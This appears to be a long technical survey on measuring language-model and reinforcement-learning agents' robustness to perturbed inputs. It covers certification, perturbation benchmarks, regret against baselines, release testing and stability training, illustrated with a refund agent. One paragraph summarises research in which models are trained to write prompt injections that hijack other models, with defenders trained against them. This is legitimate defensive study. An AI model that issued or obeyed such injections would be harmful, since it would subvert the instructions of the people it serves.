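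Their third method certifies each step separately. It follows every action that the certificates cannot rule out and takes the lowest return among the resulting episodes as a lower bound. The method works only if the same action always has the same result. It can also require a lot of computation, since twenty steps with two possible actions each can produce over a million episodes. In their tests, the lower bound often equalled the return under attack, so the bound was exact and the search had found the worst case.

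### A certified measure for continuous actions

For continuous actions such as steering, the action will usually change at least slightly, so the proof has to limit how far it moves. Sun and colleagues take the median action over the noisy copies. If the input changes by at most ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original actions, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). Their 2024 measure, action divergence, is

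average of ‖upper limit − lower limit‖ / 2ε

over the states the agent visits and several values of ε. With σ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If those are steering angles of 1° and 3°, the divergence is 2/0.2 = 10° per unit of input change. It is a worst-case version of the ratio of action change to input change.

The table shows action divergence for three agents smoothed during training and each agent's lowest score under four attacks, averaged over both robots on a normalised scale.

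| Training | Divergence, Walker2d | Divergence, Hopper | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.23 |
| Against a learned adversary | 4.2 | 9.0 | 0.45 |
| Penalty for changing actions | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The agent with the lowest divergence did best under attack. But the agent trained against an adversary had higher divergence than the standard agent on both robots and still scored about twice as much. Certifying action stability therefore cannot replace measuring return.

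### The largest error a policy can tolerate

An engineer may know how much performance loss is acceptable but not how inaccurate a sensor will become. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) study agents that receive observations with known probabilities instead of the true state. They look for the largest δ such that, if every observation probability changes by at most δ, the policy's value falls by no more than a chosen limit.

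For any candidate δ, the method computes the lowest value among all observation models within that distance. Increasing δ only adds models, so the worst case can never improve. The method can therefore use binary search, which locates δ to within one ten-millionth after about 24 halvings.

The tolerable error varies greatly between tasks. In Tiger, a standard problem in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, limiting the loss of value to 5% allows a δ of only 0.0031. If the agent normally hears correctly 85% of the time, its accuracy can fall only to about 84.7%. In RockSample, in which a robot inspects rocks and collects valuable ones, the same limit allows a δ of 0.1413, and even the worst possible observations reduce the value by only 35%.

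The allowed δ also depends on whether the error stays the same throughout an episode. For a simplified rover that checks whether sand is safe to cross, a 10% loss allows a δ of 0.1078 if the error is fixed and 0.1006 if it can vary with what the rover has already observed. The limit for varying errors is more cautious and much faster to compute for large problems.

Kraske and colleagues also compare two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90%. Each policy passes about 1% of faulty parts when used with its intended machine. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error, but the policies' clean error rates don't show this difference.

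An operator can set the loss limit from clean regret. If an agent beats the baseline by 4 points on clean inputs, a loss limit of 4 gives the largest observation error at which the agent is still guaranteed to match the baseline's clean return.

### Why these proofs do not carry over readily to text

Kraske and colleagues assume a complete model with finitely many states and observations, and a policy with limited memory. They also assume that observations the original model ruled out cannot occur. But customers constantly write messages nobody has seen before, and no one knows the probability of each message given the facts of the order.

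Smoothing uses numerical distance to measure the size of a change, which doesn't suit refund requests because a single added character can matter more than a complete rewrite. An evaluator could add noise to the model's numerical representations of words, but most of the results would match no real text. Randomly deleting words produces real text but may remove "not" and change the meaning.

An evaluator can instead list the allowed rewordings. A message with five places to change and ten alternatives for each has 100,000 versions. If an agent without rerun noise makes the same decision on all of them, this proves it is stable on those versions, but not under a different word order or a new typo. Testing a random sample takes fewer runs. If 300 random rewordings leave the decision unchanged, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of rewordings from the same source would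 change it, though the worst rewording could still be among that 1%.

Search methods are easier to apply to text than proof methods. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes language models trained to write prompt injections, which are instructions intended to hijack another model, while other models learn to resist them. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and some of the more complex ones appeared only later. The defenders also became better at resisting injections in separate tests. But an injection changes the meaning of the request by adding a hostile instruction, so resistance to it measures security rather than action stability.

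## What perturbation tests of language-model agents have found

In perturbation tests of language-model agents, small changes to instructions, data and tools still cause failures in recent models. Most of these tests measure how far each agent's score falls below its own score without the changes. Several use only 20 to 30 tasks, and none of the tests includes the kind of system that an agent would replace.

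### Reliability and accuracy over two years

In one of the broadest tests, Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and a task counts as solved only if the agent leaves the booking database in the intended state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's group used the other 26.

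Their twelve metrics cover consistency across reruns, robustness to changes, safety, and predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The metric closest to rerun noise is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

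If p is the true success rate on a task, the score (2p − 1)² equals one minus twice the chance that two runs have different outcomes. Estimating p from five runs makes the score too high on average. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.2.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even at temperature 0.

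Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how reliability is scored. Suppose an old model solves a task 10% of the time and its successor solves it 50% of the time. Accuracy rises, but consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, because the old model got the same result, failure, nine times in ten. The same effect may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Two of the three robustness metrics, which together make up two ninths of the overall score, were also close to their maximum for most models and so had little room to rise.

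The results also depend heavily on the kind of task. The same agent can have very different reliability scores on different benchmarks, according to *Key Findings*, a page on a Princeton University group's public leaderboard. On τ-bench, the most common safety violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is the most relevant result for anyone running a refund agent. However, a language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

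### Rewordings and tool failures

To test robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five casual versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that accuracy falls less on τ-bench because it allows only a few valid sequences of actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further from the answer at every step.

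Some of the rewordings may have made tasks easier. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual version mentions both France and Paris, which gives the agent two of the reasoning steps. Rewordings like this can produce new successes that offset failures elsewhere.

Agents seemed to cope much better with tool failures, but most of the injected faults never reached them. The test software injects a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error, so the agent receives an error on only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). High scores on this test are weak evidence that an agent can handle an unreliable order database.

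Gupta tested rewordings and tool failures together in *ReliabilityBench*. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, attempted 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran as a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with actions, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. Gupta ran every task twice in each design at three levels of rewording, with and without tool failures.

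Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on the most heavily reworded ones, which added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. That is 14 more failures in 160 episodes, which cover only 20 different tasks.

The evidence for comparisons between agent designs and between fault types is even weaker. Gupta concludes that ReAct is more robust than Reflexion, but at the highest level of rewording ReAct passed 72 of 80 episodes and Reflexion passed 69. Rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further calls, seemed to be the most harmful type of fault because agents passed 75 of 80 episodes with them and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. Two runs of 20 simulated tasks also can't support Gupta's general advice that operators should expect a 70% to 80% success rate in production when a benchmark reports 90%.

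### How a ratio of accuracies hides lost tasks

Rabanser's group scores robustness to wording as

R = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1).

This ratio depends only on the totals, so each new success offsets a new failure. Suppose two agents each solve 160 of 200 original tasks.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before rewording | 160 | 160 |
| Solved before, failed after | 24 | 4 |
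| Failed before, solved after | 20 | 0 |
| Solved after rewording | 156 | 156 |
| Ratio of accuracies | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Share of solved tasks lost | 15% | 2.5% |

The ratio is the same for both agents, although rewording makes agent C fail six times as many tasks that it had solved.

Shi and colleagues, who tested models on altered spreadsheets, avoid this by counting failures only among questions that the model answered correctly at first. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model answers original question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let aᵢⱼ be the same for its jth altered version. Their measure is

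loss rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ(1 − aᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ.

Across eight models, the average loss rate over two sets of questions ranged from 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. Shuffling rows or columns did little harm. The most harmful change for every model was adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations, which the models still included in their calculations.

The results here also depend on the denominator. On one set of questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 34.9% of the answers it had got right and GPT-5.5 lost 17.0%. A second measure averages the loss over all the questions, including those the model never solved. By that measure, the losses were 8.1% and 9.2%, so the small model looks slightly more robust, but only because it had solved far fewer questions at the start.

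Counting only the tasks an agent solved on its first run introduces a different error, because some of those successes were lucky. The agent in the earlier example, which averages 80% but solves 28% of tasks only half the time, would fail 8.75% of the tasks it first solved on an identical rerun. That is nearly as high as Claude Sonnet 5's loss rate on altered data, so an evaluator should also calculate the loss rate for a rerun of the original tasks and compare it with the loss rate on altered ones.

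The loss rate also leaves out gains, which an operator needs to count when choosing between two systems. It is a good measure of harm to customers whom the agent used to serve correctly, but calculating regret requires the agent's full score on the perturbed inputs.

### Removing, adding and falsifying information

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten recent models with a wider range of changes. Each change removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect in one of four parts of the agent's input: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the tools. This gives twelve kinds of change. Each model attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once in the original form and once with each kind of change, which makes 300 perturbed episodes per model on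 each benchmark.

APEX-Agents contains professional tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications and scores each one as a pass or a fail. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks under perturbation. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. The relative loss was larger on Toolathlon, but the loss in points was larger on APEX-Agents (15.3, compared with 6.6). Regret is a difference in points, so relative losses can mislead someone who wants to calculate it.

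The most harmful changes differed between the benchmarks. Among the five models with detailed results, changes to written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and irrelevant additions were worse than omissions or errors. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change.

Eight of the twelve kinds of change remove or falsify information. They would not belong in a test of action stability because the agent should often respond to them by checking another source or asking the user first, even though the final answer stays the same. Xu's group allowed for this by having the simulated user supply a missing fact if the agent asked.

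In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The buyer was worth 17.1 times its yearly earnings. The target earned $466 million a year and cost 4.5 times that. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × $466 million, or about $5.9 billion. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes, although it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent didn't look for the missing number or ask for it. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by $466 million and reported the target's price, about $2.1 billion, as the value added.

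This kind of failure seems to be common. Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the clean task. In 27, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible error was accepting a false value and carrying it into later steps. Because the researchers read only failures, they couldn't measure how often agents notice a problem and recover.

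Shi and colleagues found something similar when they made spreadsheet questions impossible to answer. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 24% on a scale where 100% means that a model always refuses or asks for clarification. Models averaged 16.5% when information was missing and only 0.5% when the data contradicted itself. A refund agent that finds two different delivery dates may well pick one without mentioning the other.

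Xu's group also reports that subtle changes to tools did more harm than obvious ones. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. A plausible explanation is that an agent gets an error when it calls a missing tool but no warning when a tool's description is false. However, there were only 19 cases of each change, so the difference is between a net loss of four tasks and a net loss of one.

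AgentNoiseBench, another 2026 benchmark, covers a type of input that Xu's group did not perturb. According to Xu and colleagues, it adds noise to users' instructions and to the results that tools return, while keeping each task solvable. A noisy result can arrive halfway through an episode, after the agent has already acted on earlier results, whereas a false tool description stays the same throughout.

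### Capability and cost

More capable models tended to lose less in the *AgentPerturb* tests, but the link was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. With only ten models, the tests could easily have missed a moderate link. The three models that scored highest on a general capability index, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, had an average relative loss less than half that of the other seven. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by only one point on that index, and their relative losses on APEX-Agents were 4.4% and 46.6%. The models' ranking by relative loss also changed almost completely from one benchmark to the other, so a general capability score is a poor substitute for testing an agent on its own tasks.

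Perturbations can make an agent use more tokens even when it succeeds. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful episodes used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Median token use hardly changed. A small number of very long episodes, some of them near-endless loops, accounted for the increase in the average.

A similar rise in cost would roughly halve the refund agent's advantage over the retailer's old rules, even if the agent made no more mistakes. Its regret against those rules is −0.035 at 15 cents a request and would be −0.017 at 26 cents. Capping episode length would limit the cost but would cause some episodes to fail.

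### A regret that changes sign

Xu and colleagues publish clean and perturbed scores for every model but do not report the regret of one model against another. The table gives this regret for three pairs of models from the same developers, calculated by subtracting the agent's published score from the baseline's.

| Agent | Baseline | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed |
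|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4.0 | +33.3 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | Kimi-K2.6 | +28.0 | +19.4 | −8.0 | −6.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | −16.0 | −19.0 | +8.0 | +11.6 |

On the clean APEX-Agents tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84.0, so an operator looking only at clean scores would choose Flash. On the perturbed tasks, Flash fell 41.0 points to 47.0 and Pro fell 3.7 points to 80.3. Flash's regret against Pro on the perturbed tasks is therefore −4.0 + 41.0 − 3.7 = +33.3 points. Flash would be the worse choice if more than about 11% of live tasks resembled the perturbed ones.

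The perturbed regret in this reversal is much more certain than the clean regret. Each clean score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so one task is worth four points. The standard error of the clean regret could be as high as 10 points, so Flash may be no better than Pro on clean tasks. Even if we count all twelve versions of a task as one observation, the standard error of the perturbed regret is at most about 13 points, unless the two models tend to fail on different tasks.

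However, Flash's 41.0-point loss on APEX-Agents is hard to reconcile with the 30 failures that Xu's group examined. These were supposed to be all the episodes in which Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the perturbed one. Twenty were on Toolathlon, or 6.7% of 300, which matches the drop of 6.6 points there. Only ten were on APEX-Agents, and ten failures in 300 episodes would explain at most 3.3 points of the loss. The rest could have come mostly from answers that earned less partial credit without counting as failures, but anyone choosing between the two models should check the individual episode scores before relying on the +33.3.

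Some changes in the sign of regret are too small to be meaningful. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline in Gupta's test, GPT-4o has a regret of +1.9 points on the original requests, a difference of three episodes in 160, and −0.6 points at the highest level of rewording, a difference of one episode.

### Investment decisions after summarising

An agent that works with long documents often reads a summary written by another model. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a summary leads to the same investment decision as the full text, using company filings and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors.

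In *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026), four models summarised reports from the 100 largest American listed companies in 20 points each and were told to preserve the direction of the decision. A Gemini 3.1 Flash model then recommended buying, holding or selling the shares, once from the summary and once from the full text. Its recommendation changed in about 11% of cases for filings and 9% for earnings calls when it read the same full text twice, and in a quarter to a third of cases when it read a summary instead.

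Subtracting the rerun noise leaves roughly 14 to 24 percentage points that the summaries might explain. This is an approximation, because the reruns used the full text, and decisions based on a summary may vary more between reruns.

The comparison cannot give regret because it treats the full text as the standard and does not measure whether the shares went up. A changed recommendation may therefore be no worse than the original. Summarising also removes information, so this is a harsher test than rewording. Lee and colleagues found that summaries often kept an important fact but dropped its caveats. For example, a summary might keep "sales rose 20%" and omit that most of the rise came from a one-off order. Different models also kept different parts of the same document, so replacing the summarising model could change decisions even if the deciding model stayed the same.

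*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether seeing an image unrelated to the payoffs changed how models chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Images with a positive emotional tone raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' stated estimates of the chance that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to the mathematically correct values. A test of action stability therefore has to record the choice itself, because the estimates alone would have made the models look stable.

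### The missing outside baseline

None of the studies by Rabanser, Gupta, Shi, Xu and Lee reports how an existing automated system, a set of fixed rules or a human expert would perform on the perturbed inputs. The first four compare several models, but they define robustness by how much each model's performance drops from its own results on unperturbed inputs. Lee's study compares decisions with one another and does not measure reward.

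A model that scores poorly on clean tasks can look robust if perturbation lowers its score only slightly. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss of the ten models, at 2.5%, but it scored only 40.0 on the clean tasks and 39.0 on the perturbed ones, the third-lowest perturbed score. Its predecessor, Kimi-K2.6, lost 14.1% but still scored 58.4 on the perturbed tasks. Replacing Kimi-K2.6 with Kimi-K3 because of its smaller relative loss would lower the perturbed score by 19.4 points.

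Readers can sometimes calculate the missing comparison. Multiplying a model's accuracy ratio by its clean accuracy gives its perturbed accuracy, and subtracting one model's perturbed accuracy from another's gives the regret between them. This works only if both models faced the same perturbed tasks and neither ratio reached the cap of 1. The result covers only the models in the study, which seldom include an operator's existing system.

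Without an outside baseline, it is also unclear how much of each loss a sound policy could have avoided. Rabanser and colleagues note that people typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly, but that figure is for the original wording. Giving a few analysts the acquisition task with the deleted number, along with the same notes and slides, would show whether the omission is easy to repair. The agent's failure would be a sign of brittleness if most of them found the 17.1 in the slide deck, but the test would be at fault if most of them also answered $2.1 billion.

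## Deciding on release, monitoring and repair

An operator uses regret and action stability to decide whether to release an agent, when to take work away from it and how to repair it. The operator should set limits for both measures before seeing any results, because almost any small loss can look acceptable to a team that has built an agent and wants to launch it.

### Testing against a limit on regret

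Suppose the retailer would accept a regret of up to 3 percentage points because the agent can answer customers at night. The test should start from the assumption that the agent is at least 3 points worse than the baseline, and the retailer should release the agent only if the results rule that out. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The agent passes if

measured regret + 1.645 × standard error < 3 points.

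The factor 1.645 gives an agent whose true regret is exactly 3 points a 5% chance of passing.

If a finding of "no significant difference" from the baseline were enough for release, a worse agent would be more likely to pass a smaller test. With 50 tasks and a paired variance of 0.18, the standard error is 6 points, so an agent that scored 11 points below the baseline would pass. In a non-inferiority test of the same size, even an agent that scored the same as the baseline would fail.

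The number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · v / (limit − true regret)²,

where v is the variance of the paired difference. With v at 0.18, a limit of 3 points and a true regret of zero, n is 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.03², or about 1,240 tasks.

| Limit (points) | True regret (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 445 |
| 3 | −1 | 700 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,240 |
| 3 | +1 | 2,780 |
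| 1 | 0 | 11,130 |

The agent in the earlier 200-task example had a measured regret of −4 points, with a standard error of 3.0. Its upper limit is +0.9, so it passes, although the data do not show that it is better than the baseline. An agent with a true regret of zero would pass a 200-task test only about 26% of the time.

A short pilot test can estimate v. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied policies that control simulated robots from camera images and written instructions. When they ran one policy twice from the same 500 starting positions, the outcomes differed in only 4% of episodes. If a baseline and an agent differed that rarely, v would be about 0.04 and the retailer would need only 275 tasks.

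Testing many versions makes a false pass more likely. If the retailer tries ten versions that are each exactly 3 points worse than the baseline, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Retesting the passing version on new tasks lowers the chance of a false pass to about 2%.

The operator also has to check that the baseline is working properly. When Li and colleagues first ran OpenVLA, an existing robot policy, it succeeded in 30.0% of 20 episodes, although its developers had published a rate of 84.7%. The model's instructions were being processed differently because of a modified software library, which produced no error message and had the same version number as the standard one. With the standard library, OpenVLA scored 85.6%. An agent scoring 70% would have had a regret of −40 points against the broken baseline and +16 against the working one.

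### Limits for kinds of request and for severe errors

The retailer's agent has an overall regret of −0.06, so it would pass an overall limit despite its regret of +0.25 on gift returns. The retailer therefore needs a limit for each important kind of request. If there are five kinds and a sound agent has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising the chance to 96% per test gives it an 80% chance of passing all five. With a limit of 10 points for each kind, reaching 96% takes about 200 requests of each kind.

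The retailer should also set a limit on perturbed regret and test it in the same way, unless a certificate guarantees the agent's actions.

Severe errors need their own limit because every overturned decision scores 0, whether the agent wrongly denied a $20 refund or paid out ten times the purchase price. After running costs, the agent gains 0.035 points per request over the old rules, worth 21 cents. If one request in 1,000 leads to a $540 overpayment, the average loss is 54 cents per request, more than twice the gain. At that rate, a test of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no such error.

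If 3,000 requests produce no overpayment, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For this error, it would be cheaper and safer to have the payment software reject any refund above the purchase price.

### Running the baseline in shadow

After release, the retailer can keep running the old rules in shadow. The rules receive every live request and record a decision, but only the agent's decision takes effect.

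With shadow running, auditors need to review only the requests on which the two systems' final decisions differ, because identical decisions earn the same reward. Suppose the systems disagree on 250 of 1,000 requests, and on those 250 the agent's decisions earn an average reward of 0.62 and the rules' decisions 0.38. Regret is then 0.25 × (0.38 − 0.62) = −0.06, the same figure auditors would get by reviewing all 1,000.

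However, this comparison gives only hindsight regret, because the rules can use only the information the agent collected. To estimate policy regret, the retailer can send a random 5% of customers to the old rules from their first message. The agent and the rules then serve different customers, so the comparison is unpaired and takes longer. Ruling out a 3-point loss would require the rules to handle about 1,150 of 23,000 requests.

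### Replaying requests and retesting after changes

Shadow running doesn't measure action stability, because each customer writes only one version of a request. To measure it, the retailer can replay a sample of logged requests each week with payments disabled. Running 300 requests twice in the original wording and twice in a new wording takes 1,200 runs, which cost $180 at 15 cents each.

The retailer should repeat the release tests after any change to the model, prompt, tools or supporting software, and after each update if the agent keeps learning. Even a change meant only to save money can make the agent fail far more often. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, compressed a small language model trained to shop online. Its success rate was 57.0% before compression, 45.2% after they stored its weights with six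 bits each, and 2.3% after they removed a fifth of the channels in some of its layers.

### Returning work to the baseline

If regret is high for one kind of request, the retailer can go back to the old rules for that kind. With the rules handling gift returns and the agent handling everything else, the average return rises from 0.88 to 0.905. The retailer should confirm this gain on new requests, because measured regret for one kind of request can be high by chance.

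The handover should happen at the start of a task. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an agent can reach states from which even the baseline cannot recover good performance. For example, a robot that has started to fall may need a different controller than it would when standing.

Conservative bandits automate the choice between an agent and a baseline while the operator is still learning how good the agent is. Safe policy improvement builds a new policy from old records, whereas a conservative bandit collects new ones under a limit on losses. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their rule is

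total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every t,

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the share the company can afford to lose.

The surplus over this minimum is a budget for trying alternatives. If the old refund rules average 0.82 and α is 5%, the minimum is 0.779 per request. Each request that the rules handle adds 0.041 to the budget. The agent's first request might earn nothing and use up 0.779 of the budget, so the rules must handle 19 requests before the agent can handle one.

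As results come in, the algorithm, Conservative UCB, replaces this worst case with a lower confidence bound on the agent's average reward. Before each request, it checks whether the budget would stay at or above zero if the agent's true average were at that bound. If not, the old rules handle the request. With the simplest confidence interval that Wu and colleagues propose, set at 95%, the rules would have to handle about 3,000 requests in total if the agent averaged 0.88 throughout. After that, the agent could handle every request without breaching the limit. If α were 10%, the rules would have to handle about 1,000.

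A simpler method uses only the baseline until the budget can cover the worst possible losses, then experiments freely. Wu and colleagues prove that this multiplies the worst-case cumulative regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 24 here. Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount of regret, and they prove that some added regret is unavoidable.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choices that depend on the features of each case. A limit on total reward still allows the agent to do badly on gift returns if it does well elsewhere. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit to every round separately, so a surplus on one request cannot offset a loss on another. With α at 5%, a decision on a gift return would need an expected reward of at least 0.90, so the agent's choice, at 0.70, would be ruled out. All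 these methods need feedback on earlier decisions, so they would adapt slowly if auditors took weeks to review refunds.

### Uncertain actions as an alarm

Audits find errors after the fact, whereas uncertainty about an action can trigger an alarm before the agent acts. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measured it in a robot policy that starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a sequence of movements. Their measure is

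U = [(1 − τ)² / τ] · [d + (1 − τ) · div v].

Here τ runs from 0 at the start to 1 when the movements are complete, and d is the number of values in the sequence. The term div v is negative when nearby partial sequences converge. U is therefore low if slightly different partial sequences would end in nearly the same movements, and high if they would stay apart.

The researchers moved the objects in ten simulated tasks further and further from their usual positions. Success fell from 99.6% to 89.8% with the smallest shift, then to 54.7%, 34.0% and 10.2%, while average uncertainty rose at every step.

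But actions can also vary because several plans are equally good. In one task, the robot had to put two moka pots on a stove and could start with either. A measure based on 20 sampled plans showed much more spread on this task than on others, while U rose only modestly because it describes the one plan the robot is about to follow. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on this task, compared with more than 90% across all ten tasks, so some of the spread may also reflect the task's difficulty. A policy can also be consistently wrong, and then there is no spread to trigger an alarm.

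An alarm is much less reliable for single episodes than for averages. Li and colleagues had a robot follow its usual instruction and recorded the actions it would have taken if the instruction had been paraphrased. Disagreement in the first five decisions predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.60, which is the chance that a failed episode has more disagreement than a successful one. Guessing would give 0.5. An alarm set to catch 80% of failures would also go off in 67.5% of successes. In their 500 episodes, 51 of which failed, it would give about 41 correct alarms and 303 false ones.

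Evaluating an alarm on whole episodes can make it look far better than it is. Successful episodes end early and failures run to the time limit, so in this test the number of decisions alone separated them almost perfectly. An operator cannot use that number as a warning because it is known only when the episode is over.

Alarm thresholds also need to be set separately for each kind of task. Li and colleagues found that a threshold meant to flag 10% of decisions flagged 39% on a different set of tasks. The retailer could send a case to staff when the refund agent's decisions on it vary, but it should also audit some of the cases that raise no alarm.

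An alarm is useful only if there is something better to do when it goes off. Ben-Ami and colleagues made the robot reconsider its plan sooner when uncertainty rose sharply, but this raised success across the four shifts only from 47.2% to 49.2%.

### Training for stability

One repair is to train the agent with a penalty for changing its action in response to small observation errors. For each state, Zhang and colleagues look for the error that their maximal action difference attack would choose, and add the resulting change in action to the training loss. A weight sets how much this stability counts relative to reward. Regret-based defence instead penalises actions that would lose a lot of reward if the observation were wrong.

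| Robot | Training | Clean reward | Reward under the worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Standard | 3,168 | 734 |
| Hopper | Attacks on half the steps | 174 | 42 |
| Hopper | Penalty | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Humanoid | Standard | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Attacks on half the steps | 234 | 98 |
| Humanoid | Penalty | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The penalty improved both scores on these robots, while simply attacking the agent during training left it unable to do the task on either one. But the penalty can lower the clean score. In the Atari game BankHeist, one version reduced it from 1,308 to 1,245 while raising the attacked score from 56 to 1,006.

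Language-model agents need a penalty that treats equivalent actions as the same even when their names differ. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) replace tool names with neutral ones such as "function_01", so that the model has to read the descriptions. They then make a second version of each tool list with new names, a new order and an inferior copy of every tool. The penalty increases with the difference between the model's probabilities for equivalent tools in the two versions. The table gives the percentage of tool calls that two small models made correctly.

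| Training and tool names | Qwen2.5-3B, original tools | Qwen2.5-3B, changed tools | Qwen3.5-4B, original tools | Qwen3.5-4B, changed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original names | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Standard, neutral names added afterwards | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Varied tool lists, neutral names | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Varied tool lists, neutral names and penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

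Most of the improvement came from the varied tool lists and neutral names, and the penalty added 1 to 2 points. Some of the changed lists included a cheaper tool that the model should have switched to, so these scores do not measure stability alone.

The repaired agent did less well in longer customer-service conversations. On τ²-bench, the score of the Qwen3.5-4B agent trained with the penalty fell the least when the tools changed, but the standard agent still scored higher with both the original and the changed tools. The repaired agent therefore had a smaller perturbation loss but positive regret against the standard agent, which it was meant to improve on.

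A consistency penalty may also add nothing. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) tested one on a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent. Accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within noise. The penalty probably didn't help because the classifier's ordinary training already grouped similar requests together.

Another repair is to train the agent on perturbed tasks. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents unclear requests and faulty tool results, which are much larger disturbances than rewordings. They kept at least half of the training attempts clean and made the noise harder only when the agent's success on noisy attempts came within 5 points of its success on clean ones. On food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 21.50 with noise and 22.25 without, up from 16.00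 and 21.25 after the same training on clean attempts only. When every training attempt was noisy, it scored 13.25 and 14.75.

The noise-trained agent also cost more to run. On retail tasks without noise, it used about 24% more tokens for replies and reasoning combined than the agent trained without noise.

Training an agent on some disturbances can help it handle others. *AgentRobustBench* reports that training on altered requests and tool lists closed about 27% of the accuracy gap caused by tool failures during a task, although the training included no such failures.

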